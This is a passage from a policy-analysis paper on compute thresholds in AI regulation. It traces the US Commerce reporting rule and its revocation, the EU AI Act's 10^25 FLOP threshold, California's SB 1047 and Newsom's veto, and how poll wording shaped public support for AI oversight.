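This legal basis shaped the argument Commerce had to make. In its proposal in the Federal Register (2024), the department argued that makers of weapons, sensors and security software already used AI and that more capable models would improve those products, so the government had to know which companies could build such models. It then argued that the military could not rely on a model without knowing how its developer had tested and secured it. It raised the danger of misuse by enemies or terrorists only after making these arguments, although the White House had presented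 the same duty to the public mainly as a matter of safety.

### Quarterly reports from at most 15 companies

On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, Commerce sent a one-time mandatory survey to companies it had identified as likely developers. Under the rule proposed on September 11, companies would have emailed the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which mainly runs export controls, every quarter to say whether they planned to cross a threshold in the next six months. If a company did, BIS would have sent it questions to answer within 30 days. Companies that no longer qualified would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters before they could stop reporting.

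A company that ignored the rule could face criminal prosecution, according to a law-firm note published by Mondaq. The demands on companies that complied were small. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them rich, and that the model threshold was higher than the compute behind "all or virtually all models in use." It expected the reports to take all companies a combined 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that would be about 333 hours each, or two months of one person's work.

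Commerce's proposal also defined training to include fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to particular tasks. The order had not made clear whether that compute counted. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, warned that a developer could therefore stop just short of 10^26 operations and then improve the model through fine-tuning. Commerce also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Counting the pair as one would have doubled the amount of training allowed below the threshold.

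At least ten organizations commented before the October 11 deadline, counting only those that published or announced their comments. Five were trade associations, companies or groups concerned mainly with innovation, and five were groups that work on the dangers of advanced AI. By comparison, the EPA's 2006 plan to loosen the toxics inventory drew more than 100,000 comments.

Business groups mostly asked for less paperwork. CCIA (2024), a trade association of computer, internet and communications companies, supported the government's aim but wanted reports once or twice a year. So did SIIA (2024), which represents software companies and also pressed for confidentiality. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted annual reports and found no adequate justification for quarterly ones. After surveying its members, it added that the Commerce Department had underestimated the work, since a report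 would need contributions from engineers, testers, lawyers and the staff who forecast demand for computing. The Center for Data Innovation, part of the technology think tank ITIF (2024), asked for different treatment of open-source models. Hugging Face (2024), a company that hosts such models, also filed a comment.

The safety groups wanted the government to learn more. *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed extra reports whenever something significant and unexpected happened. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous capabilities, also recommended stronger requirements. Two organizations wanted the government to have information beyond the companies' own accounts. Chaudhry's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, asked for a confidential channel for employees and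 a registry of chips. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggested letting staff and outside evaluators report voluntarily.

This closely resembles Gormley's "board room", though with a few more participants. The trade associations did not try to block the rule, and the most prominent dispute was over how often 15 companies should report by email. Culpepper's account fits the companies' moderate requests, and it also allows for a small group of safety researchers being heard. Commerce never issued a final rule, so it is impossible to know whether it would have granted the companies annual reporting.

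Four weeks before the presidential election, the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the quarterly reports and urged Congress to authorize them explicitly.

### What the public and Congress noticed

The White House listed the reporting duty first in its 2023 fact sheet, saying that developers of the most powerful systems would have to share their safety test results with the government. Early news stories repeated this. But the fact sheet did not mention the 10^26 threshold, and readers who wanted the number usually had to look in the order itself.

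The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favors strict rules, polled voters soon after Biden signed the order and reported that about two-thirds supported it. The poll asked about the order as a whole, so the result is weak evidence of opinion on the reporting rule and no evidence of how many people had heard of the rule before being polled. A year later, the main exit poll for the presidential election offered voters a choice of five issues: democracy, the economy, abortion, immigration and foreign policy. AI was not on the list, which shows that the pollsters and news organizations behind the poll ranked it below those five.

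In *House Document 118-75*, Biden formally notified Congress of one part of section 4.2, the new duties for cloud companies whose foreign customers trained large models. Those duties relied on emergency powers, and presidents must report their use of such powers to Congress. Congress never voted on the domestic reporting rule, which relied on the Defense Production Act instead.

Some Republicans and free-market groups objected to this use of a defense law. In March 2024 a House Oversight subcommittee led by Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, held a hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI". The hearing is evidence of legislative attention, but it was about presidential power, and a member could oppose the use of the act without having a view on compute thresholds.

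In December 2024, Mitt Romney and four other senators from both parties introduced a bill to create an office in the Commerce Department to oversee AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Romney was about to retire, and the bill expired two weeks later when that Congress ended.

### How the rule ended

Trump first promised to cancel the order at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, where he linked it to the censorship of Americans' speech. The Republican Party repeated the promise in its July 2024 platform and accused Biden of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. Neither criticism focused on the compute threshold or the quarterly reports, which were part of one section of an order that had become a partisan symbol.

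Trump kept the promise on January 20, 2025, a few hours after taking office, with an order revoking 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. Executive Order 14110 was the 59th item on the list, at section 2(ggg), according to a note in the U.S. Code. Reuters reported its revocation and mentioned the loss of safety-test reports. But few political reporters had time for it, because Trump also pardoned people convicted over the attack on the Capitol that day and began withdrawing the country from the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement.

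Few people outside government had reason to defend the reports either. Commerce had promised to keep them confidential, as the Defense Production Act requires, so researchers and journalists had never used them. They also had no list of the companies that had answered the January 2024 survey. Only officials and the companies themselves could have noticed if the reports disappeared, whereas users of the toxics inventory noticed when the EPA tried to take their data away.

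Using Epoch AI's data, Pistillo and Villalobos found no known model above the 10^26 threshold at the end of December 2024, so defenders of the rule could not point to a public model that it had covered. Companies still had to report plans to train one, and officials may have learned a good deal about those plans from the survey.

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, directing agencies to review their actions under Biden's order and undo any that conflicted with the new policy. It became better known than the revocation order, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) mistakenly identifies it as the order that revoked Biden's. This error in a specialist paper suggests that few people had studied the repeal closely.

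There is no evidence that Commerce finished the quarterly rule. In February 2026, a third-party tracker of federal rules still listed the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as a proposal, with no final rule. The listing is weak evidence of the rule's formal status because a tracker can miss a withdrawal notice, but the instruction behind the rule was no longer in effect.

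Washington returned to the subject in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's order. Participation is voluntary for companies under the new order, however. According to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), one of the order's two main parts deals with voluntary disclosure of "covered frontier models" before release. Defense One (2026) reported that the order encourages developers to give the government access 30 days before the public and forbids agencies to require licenses. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, but the administration dropped that request after companies complained of overregulation. Business influence is easier to see here than in 2024 because reporters saw both versions.

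### How 10^25 entered the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when few people outside the industry used large language models. Its draft classified AI systems by use, such as hiring or policing, and had no rules for general-purpose models. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made this omission hard to defend. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on every developer of a foundation model, whatever its size.

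Negotiators for the Parliament, the member states and the Commission worked out a compromise on the final text in closed meetings called "trilogues". The negotiators publish no minutes, and outsiders follow the talks through leaks. That autumn Spain, which chaired the member states' side, proposed tiers, with light duties for most foundation models and heavier ones for the most capable. The negotiators then needed a way to tell the tiers apart, and compute was one of the few criteria they could express as a number.

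France, Germany and Italy nearly ended that discussion. In November they rejected binding rules for foundation models and circulated a paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France wanted to protect Mistral AI, a Paris company founded that spring, and Germany had its own AI developer, Aleph Alpha. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that the law should regulate products rather than the underlying models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, also helped the company. Specialist reporters, above all at the Brussels outlet Euractiv, covered the dispute closely, but it received little attention by the standards of national politics.

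The final negotiations began on December 6, 2023. Negotiators largely agreed on rules for general-purpose models by the end of the first night, then spent much of the remaining time on police use of facial recognition before announcing a deal late on December 8. Every general-purpose model would face some transparency rules. Models trained with more than 10^25 operations would also face heavier duties, including testing and protection against theft, unless the developer could show that its model posed no systemic risk.

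The 10^25 threshold lay just below GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, which Belfield puts at 2 × 10^25. The Commission explained that the threshold would capture GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Mistral's models of that autumn were well below it. France had lost the argument for self-regulation, but Mistral, the company France most wanted to protect, avoided the heavier duties, at least for a while.

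This is partly what Culpepper would predict. A company with expertise and a friendly government helped narrow a rule that voters hardly knew about. But business did not get what it had asked for, and the largest American developers became subject to a threshold one-tenth of the one in Biden's order. Disagreement may have contributed to this outcome. Parliament had backed its negotiators' position in a public vote, and European governments could more easily accept a rule aimed at American companies than one aimed at their own.

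President Macron attacked the deal within days, warning that Europe would regulate things it would no longer produce. France and Germany withheld their support for weeks, but on February 2, 2024, ambassadors of all 27 member states approved the text. The Parliament approved it in March by 523 votes to 46. Because that vote covered more than 100 articles, we can't infer from it what members thought of the 10^25 threshold.

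Mistral's role became a wider news story only between those two votes. On February 26 Microsoft announced a partnership with the company and a €15 million investment. Several members of the Parliament asked whether France, in defending a European company, had also served Microsoft's interests, but it was too late to affect the text.

### From guidelines to fines

The duties for new general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025. Before then, officials had to decide what the threshold measured, and their choices could matter as much as the number. A consultation draft in April 2025 set the lower threshold, for general-purpose models, at 10^22 FLOP. The Commission raised it to 10^23 in its final guidelines in July, so the law covered fewer small models. The higher threshold stayed at 10^25.

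The guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company generally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Pistillo and Villalobos had estimated that fine-tuning measurably improved performance once it reached 14.4% of the original compute, and they recommended that the United States count it toward the 10^26 threshold when it exceeded 15%. The European rule allows much more modification before new duties begin, although it determines who is responsible for a model, while their proposal concerned how much compute a model has used.

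The counting rule matters for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. Suppose training the small model takes 2 × 10^24 operations. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend allowing for compute savings of up to ten times, which could bring its count to 2 × 10^25 and put it over the European threshold. The guidelines don't count the large model's training, so the small model stays far below the threshold. Officials settled this after a month's consultation, when the legislators who had fought over foundation models were no longer involved.

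In July 2025 dozens of European executives, including Mistral's Arthur Mensch, signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause in parts of the wider AI Act. Later that month Mistral agreed to sign the code of practice, which developers can voluntarily use to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also signed, but Meta refused. Most of the large developers evidently decided that they could accept the duties above 10^25 FLOP, or at least that refusing would be worse for them.

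The Commission proposed wider changes in November 2025, in a package known as the Digital Omnibus. The resulting law took effect in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring until December 2027 and August 2028. The proposal did not change the 10^25 threshold, and the main changes in the final law did not affect it. Some researchers wanted a higher threshold, and Ansari cites a proposal to raise it to 10^26 with periodic reviews. Ansari also notes that the act lets the Commission change the threshold but has no formula for adjusting it automatically.

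On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test models itself and order developers to restrict or withdraw them. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Did the statute save the European threshold?

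The obvious explanation for the difference is legal form. Trump could revoke Biden's order with a signature. The European threshold could be repealed only if the Commission proposed a new law and a majority of the Parliament and a large majority of member states approved it. France and Germany disliked the rules on foundation models in 2023, but the two countries could not remove them on their own afterward.

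A president's power to revoke an order does not explain why he uses it, though. Biden kept Trump's 2019 and 2020 orders on AI. American export controls on advanced chips are also easier to change than a statute, because the Commerce Department makes them by regulation. The controls, as Ansari describes, use performance thresholds to decide which chips need a license. Biden's administration introduced them in October 2022, and Trump kept the system while loosening parts of it. The controls had supporters in both parties who wanted to limit China's access to chips, while the reporting rule's supporters were a few safety groups and an administration that had just lost an election.

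Finishing the quarterly rule before January 2025 might not have helped either, because the new administration could have stopped enforcing it. In its last days, the Biden administration completed a separate export rule that restricted the transfer to many countries of weights from models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In May 2025, the new administration announced that it would rescind that rule and would not enforce it in the meantime.

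A statute would have been harder to undo than Biden's order. Congress passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 as part of an annual defense bill, overriding a veto that Trump had issued for unrelated reasons, and the act remained in force under both later administrations. The comparison is imperfect because the act mainly coordinates federal research and gives companies little to complain about. Still, it suggests that a reporting rule placed in a defense bill might not have become part of a campaign promise.

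Attention to Biden's order as a whole helps explain the American repeal more than attention to the rule it contained. The order fits Yglesias and Bazelon's account of how a president's achievements become partisan targets. The companies' comments show no sign of a comparable campaign against the reports themselves. Trump might have ended the rule even if he had judged it separately, since he opposed most regulation of AI developers, but he never had to make that judgment in public.

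Executives and governments watched the AI Act far more closely in 2025 than the American companies had watched section 4.2, yet the 10^25 threshold survived. Being written into a statute can't be the whole reason, because the high-risk duties were in the same statute and the Omnibus postponed them. Those duties reached many more companies, including ordinary European employers and manufacturers, and the technical standards needed for them were late. On the figures Pistillo and Villalobos use, about 20 models appeared to exceed 10^25 at the end of 2024, and most came from a few large developers outside Europe. A European politician who wanted to help local business therefore had more to gain from delaying the high-risk duties than from changing the threshold.

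## 2024: how California's SB 1047 turned a threshold into a public dispute

Hardly anyone in the California Legislature opposed Senate Bill 1047 at first. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on February 7, 2024, with the same threshold as Biden's order, 10^26 operations. The state Senate passed it on May 21 by 32 votes to 1. Digital Democracy's *SB 1047*, a page in a database of legislative hearings, lists four minutes for the bill on the Senate floor that day. By the end of September, Elon Musk and more than 100 film and television figures had endorsed the bill, and Nancy Pelosi had opposed it. Governor Newsom had also vetoed it by then, citing the threshold as a main reason.

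### What the final bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version that reached Newsom, applied to a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan that included tests. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure; and harm on that scale from a model that acted with little supervision and did what would be a crime if a person did it. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not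 release the model.

AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* reproduces the remaining provisions, which included yearly outside audits, whistleblower protections, and reports of safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. Cloud companies had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model. The attorney general could sue a developer for up to 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, but only if the violation had injured someone, damaged or stolen property, or created an imminent threat. A court could also award damages, including punitive damages.

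Biden's order had only required companies to report. SB 1047 could stop a release, so its threshold mattered more. Casper and colleagues defend crude thresholds on the grounds that mistakes do little harm. That argument applies to the bill's incident reports but not to a ban on releasing a product.

### Operations and dollars

The $100 million test was not in the original bill. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on April 2, the bill then covered any model above 10^26 operations and any model likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks. The benchmark clause was a loose evaluation threshold. As training methods improved, a small company might have matched the performance of a 10^26 model for much less money and been covered too. By June 5 the cost test had replaced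 the benchmark clause.

Unlike a fixed compute threshold, the bill's $100 million cost test would have covered fewer models as computing got cheaper. At the optimistic 2024 price that Heim and Koessler used, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million and $100 million would buy about 1.4 × 10^26, so the cost test was already stricter than the compute test. If the price halved, a developer could use nearly 2.9 × 10^26 operations before the law applied. The bill also raised the dollar figure each year with inflation.

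The revision clause could not correct for this. The bill required a state agency to update the compute thresholds every year from 2027, with the approval of a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. But as *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* notes, the agency could not change the dollar amounts. It could exempt more models by raising the compute figure, but it could not cover any model that cost less than $100 million, however dangerous. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis by the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on June 18, acknowledged that legislators might have to pass another law if a model below that cost proved dangerous.

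The rule for fine-tuned models determined who was responsible when one company altered another's model. A company that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a model, at a cost of more than $10 million, took on a developer's duties. Below that, the original developer generally stayed responsible. The committee's staff doubted that this was workable. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, while the company's own guidance implied that fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, or one part in 65 million, could start to change a model's behavior. Yet the bill left the original developer responsible for changes that used up to nearly a third of the compute threshold for training a model.

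A late amendment added the $10 million test to the definition of a new model and also to the definition of a "derivative", an altered copy for which the original developer remained responsible. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million was neither. This looks like a drafting mistake, and developers would still have had to consider later changes in their safety plans. The clause governed the cheapest way to make a safe model dangerous, but few of the people who argued about the bill that summer discussed it.

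### From a four-minute debate to a national argument

Start-up investors and developers of open models, whose parameters anyone can download, began to organize against the bill around the time of the Senate vote. In June, Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, and many of the founders it backs published a letter objecting to it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also campaigned against the bill. Wiener answered both firms in an open letter on July 1, accusing them of making inaccurate claims.

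The Assembly's privacy committee had spent 55 minutes on the bill on June 18 and passed it 8–0. Its staff complained of "commentary, consternation, and misconception". They listed 62 organizations that had registered a position: 39 in support, 19 against, and two on each side that wanted amendments. That compares with the ten or so known to have commented on the federal reporting rule that autumn. Many of the supporters were AI safety groups and small technology companies. The opponents were mostly trade associations, including some with no obvious stake in frontier models, such as the Flasher Barricade Association, whose members supply roadwork equipment. None of the largest AI developers was listed under its own name.

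On July 2 the Assembly's judiciary committee passed the bill 9–1, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. Most of the famous figures joined the dispute in August. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in *Fortune* that the bill would harm American AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award for work on neural networks, signed a letter in favor. Gormley's term "operating room" describes this stage well, because legislators who could not judge the 10^26 threshold themselves had to choose between experts.

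Eight California Democrats in Congress, led by Zoe Lofgren, asked Newsom on August 15 to veto the bill if it passed. Casper and colleagues quote the members' claim that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Pelosi called the bill ill-informed on August 16. OpenAI opposed it on August 21, arguing that the federal government should make such rules. Its competitor Anthropic wrote to Newsom the same day that the amended bill "likely presents a feasible compliance burden", as quoted in IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. Musk, who owned the AI developer xAI, announced his support for the bill on August 26.

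The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate approved the amended text 30 to 9 the next day. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies then urged Newsom to sign it. More than 100 people from film and television, including Mark Hamill and Jane Fonda, did the same in a letter five days before the veto. At a technology conference in mid-September, Newsom said the bill had attracted much more public discussion than the other AI bills awaiting his decision.

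### Were start-ups and open models covered?

The final text of SB 1047 did not regulate ordinary start-ups, despite claims that it would. It applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million on computing for one model, or more than $10 million fine-tuning a model that was already covered. The sponsors' explainer, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, said that the vast majority of AI start-ups would have little or no new duty, and the bill's definitions support this. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the whole bill and supported it, reached the same conclusion. Orrick (2024), a law firm that was not campaigning on the bill, also agreed. It warned of "substantial compliance obligations" but said they would apply to the most powerful and well-funded models.

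Start-ups had more reason to worry in April, when the bill still had the benchmark clause and no cost test. Much of the later criticism would have fitted that version better. The later version could still have hurt start-ups indirectly, because many of them build products on models that large companies give away, and the law might have discouraged those companies from doing so.

It is harder to say whether the bill would have discouraged them. Meta's largest open model that summer, Llama 3.1 405B, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so the bill would not have covered it. A successor three times as large could have crossed the threshold. The sponsors pointed out that a developer could still publish a covered model after testing it. But a company that publishes a model's parameters can't stop strangers from removing its safeguards, and according to the committee staff's figures, a little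 fine-tuning may be enough to do so. Developers of open models would therefore have found it harder than their competitors to show that they had taken reasonable care. The critics were right about this, although the sponsors could answer that openly releasing a model that can help build weapons is riskier.

Another popular claim was that every downloaded model would need a kill switch. The text the committee received in June was unclear on this point. The committee's amendments limited the requirement to models and copies that the developer controlled, and the final bill kept that limit.

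Critics also said that developers could go to prison. Until August, the bill required a senior officer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. An officer could have been prosecuted for perjury for knowingly lying in the certificate, but not for making an honest mistake about a model's safety.

### What the amendments changed

| | April | June 18, as the committee proposed | Final, August |
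|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, or similar benchmark performance | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | Same as June |
| Standard for safety | Exclude hazardous capabilities, or adopt safeguards | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Officer's certificate | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | No perjury clause |
| State body | Frontier Model Division | The division, under a five-member board | A nine-member board and no division |
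| Outside audits | No fixed requirement | Required from 2028 | Required from 2026 |
| Safety plan goes to | The division | The division | The attorney general and, with redactions, the public |

In June, a complaint from opponents made the bill stricter in one respect. An earlier version exempted developers who could show, before training, that their model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody could test a model that didn't exist yet. The committee's staff agreed and removed the exemption, so the bill now required every developer of a covered model to write a safety plan.

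The August changes mostly softened the bill. "Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard in negligence law, and developers found it less alarming than having to give an assurance. IAPP, citing TechCrunch, says many changes followed suggestions from Anthropic, though Wiener did not accept all of them. One of the bill's supporters told CalMatters (2024) that removing the Frontier Model Division weakened the bill, but he still wanted it to pass.

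The final bill weakened enforcement but made more information public. The June text required developers to send their safety plans to a state office, while the final bill required them to publish redacted versions of the plan and the auditor's report. In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, legislators gave up a "police patrol," in which the government looks for violations itself, and made it easier for outsiders to raise "fire alarms" about them.

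### The veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, wrote that a key question was whether regulation should depend on "the cost and number of computations" behind a model or on its actual risks. He objected that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialized models became just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether people used the system in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

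In his veto message, Governor Newsom rejected the arguments that there was no problem to solve and that California had no role. He agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe. He did not object to the bill's liability provisions or mention open models.

The first complaint is accurate. The protein model ESM3 would have been far below the bill's threshold, and unlike Biden's order, the bill had no lower threshold for biology models. But this is a reason to add a second threshold, and vetoing the bill did nothing about small models. The benchmark clause in the April version would have covered some cheaper models, though probably not specialized ones. The governor was partly faulting the bill for a limit that its supporters had used to reassure start-ups. Wiener replied that the governor was criticizing the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

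Newsom's complaint about deployment is weaker. It suits rules on hiring or lending software, where the harm depends on what a customer does with the system. The critical harms in SB 1047 come from what a model can do for anyone with access to it, and someone who wants help with a weapon can ask a general chatbot. The Chamber's coalition of trade associations had made the same objection in June, complaining that the bill regulated the technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications". Newsom has a point about cost. A model that passed every test would still have needed an audit each year, so crossing the threshold would have led to more than the brief extra scrutiny that Heim and Koessler have in mind. But a company that had spent $100 million on computing could probably have afforded the audits.

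Newsom also wanted a law that could keep pace with the technology and rested on evidence. The bill required yearly updates to its compute thresholds, which he didn't mention, but its fixed cost test would have prevented the agency from using those updates to cover the smaller models he was worried about. Casper and colleagues cite both his message and the Lofgren letter as examples of a demand for evidence that can defeat itself, because governments that wait for proof before requiring disclosure may never get the information they need to establish it. This argument is a good defense of the bill's audits and incident reports, but a less complete one of its power to block a release.

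Both sides cited the fact that 32 of the 50 leading AI companies were in California. Newsom took it as a reason to regulate them carefully. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), by the bill's sponsors (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action), cited it as a reason the veto was a setback for the whole world. CalChamber (2024), the state's Chamber of Commerce, thanked Newsom and said the bill would have stifled innovation.

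The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that Newsom had also enlisted experts to advise the state. One was Li, the bill's prominent academic critic. The experts' final report, by Bommasani and colleagues, took no position on any bill, but it called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and said that governments should be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its value. That position is closer to an amended version of SB 1047 than to the veto message.

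### The number, the liability or the famous names

The threshold by itself attracted little attention. While SB 1047 awaited Newsom's decision, the Commerce Department proposed a quarterly reporting rule with the same threshold, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed. CCIA and SIIA supported the aims of the Commerce rule, though both had registered opposition to SB 1047.

Liability is the most obvious difference between the two measures. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) also describes the bill as imposing a form of liability on developers. In June the Chamber's coalition had complained of harsh penalties and of being held responsible for other people's misuse. But the coalition also objected to inconsistency with federal rules, and some companies would have fought any state law of this kind, so the comparison can't fully isolate the effect of liability.

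Fear of liability explains why companies organized, but it is a weaker explanation for why other people took an interest. Legislators narrowed the liability provisions in mid-August, yet the dispute grew afterward as Pelosi, OpenAI, Musk and finally the actors joined it. The timing is only suggestive, because the legislative session ended on August 31 and any disputed bill gets more coverage near a deadline. Still, people could follow a quarrel between Musk and Pelosi, or between scientists who disagreed about human extinction, without knowing what a FLOP was. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the sponsors, felt the need to tell KQED that people could support the bill without believing in Terminator scenarios.

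The two Senate votes come close to a test of the older theories, because they were on the same bill before and after it became famous. Yes votes fell only from 32 to 30, while noes rose from one to nine and the number of senators not voting fell from seven to one. Publicity seems mainly to have pushed reluctant senators to record a position. Contrary to the Secret Congress theory, the dispute also did not follow party lines. The best-known politicians against the bill were Democrats, as was the governor who vetoed it, while Musk, who supported it, had endorsed Trump in July.

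Culpepper's theory fits somewhat better. With the AI companies divided, legislators passed a bill that OpenAI and most of the trade associations opposed, and the final text required more public disclosure than the drafts written when the bill drew less attention. But its enforcement provisions became weaker as the bill became better known, and its opponents ultimately needed to persuade only the governor, who vetoed it.

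Legislators in other states had been watching SB 1047. Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that advises on technology bills, predicted in ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures* that other states would copy the bill or try something similar in their next sessions. Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, placed its most extensive duties on developers that passed a compute threshold and had more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

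## What people say when polled about testing, reporting and thresholds

Over nine days in August 2024, two pollsters asked Californians about SB 1047. One found 65% in favor and 25% against, while the other found 28% in favor and 46% against. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in so short a time, and the wording of the second poll explains much of the gap.

### Four descriptions of one bill

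The higher figure comes from the AI Policy Institute's *Poll* of 1,000 California voters on August 4 and 5. The lower one comes from a survey of 1,005 likely voters the following weekend. The California Chamber of Commerce, an opponent of the bill, promoted that survey to journalists.

*California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) prints the survey's questions in full. Respondents first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. They then read that SB 1047 would create a state agency to determine how companies can develop AI, and that "small startup companies" would risk fines of tens of millions of dollars if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats". The question added that such rules might drive companies and jobs away, and it gave no argument for the bill.

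The size of the fines was about right, since 10% of $100 million in computing costs is $10 million and 30% is $30 million. The part about small start-ups was wrong, given the bill's $100 million cost threshold. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) lists which developers the bill covered among the points opponents misdescribed. A Chamber spokeswoman told The American Prospect that the question came directly from the bill's language. Wiener called it a push poll, meaning a question written to change opinions rather than measure them.

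In May, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which supported the proposal, had commissioned a poll with a friendlier question. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) described a proposal requiring companies to test "the next generation of most powerful AI systems" before release, and to add reasonable safeguards if a test showed that a system could shut down the power grid or create biological weapons. This description was more accurate than the Chamber's, but it mentioned no costs or critics, which gave respondents hardly any reason to oppose the proposal. In the survey, 77% of respondents supported it, including 73% of Republicans.

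The AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (July 2024) included arguments from both sides and found 59% in favor and 20% against. The institute favors strict rules, so critics distrusted its wording too. In September it wrote a new survey with Dean Ball, a Mercatus Center researcher who was skeptical of regulating AI. The institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports the result.

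| Pollster, 2024 | What the question told respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | Companies must test the most powerful systems and add safeguards against catastrophe | 77% support |
| AI Policy Institute, July | Safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm, with both sides' arguments | 59% support, 20% oppose |
| Rosenblatt, August | A new state agency, fines for small start-ups, and a risk of losing jobs | 28% support, 46% oppose |
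| AI Policy Institute with Ball, September | Safety protocols, audits, a state board and lawsuits, with both sides' arguments | 62% support, 25% oppose |

The September figure is the most trustworthy of these because a critic helped write the question. It is close to the institute's July result, which suggests the earlier wording was reasonably fair. About 60% of Californians therefore supported the bill after hearing a case for each side.

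Respondents to the September survey also chose between the bill's named supporters, including Elon Musk, and its named critics, including Nancy Pelosi. The supporters led 48% to 33%, a smaller lead than the bill had in the earlier question. Support fell from 68% to 50% among Democrats and from 53% to 47% among Republicans. The names may have narrowed the gap between the parties, but the question also included new arguments, so the survey doesn't isolate the effect of the names.

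None of the four questions mentioned 10^26 operations or the $100 million cost test, so respondents could not have known which companies the bill covered unless they had read about it elsewhere.

### The June 2026 survey

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) contains the most detailed recent polling on testing advanced models. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely U.S. voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. On June 2, President Trump had signed the order asking developers to submit models voluntarily, according to the Star-Telegram.

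Respondents came from opt-in web panels, whose members volunteer to take surveys. The institute weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. The 4.2-point margin of error covers chance variation but not differences between people who join panels and people who don't. The institute describes its mission as helping people press lawmakers to act on AI risks, and it uses polls to do so.

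It asked about federal oversight in eight ways:

| Question | For more oversight | For less |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | 71% | 13% |
| More focus on safety review or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% |
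| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
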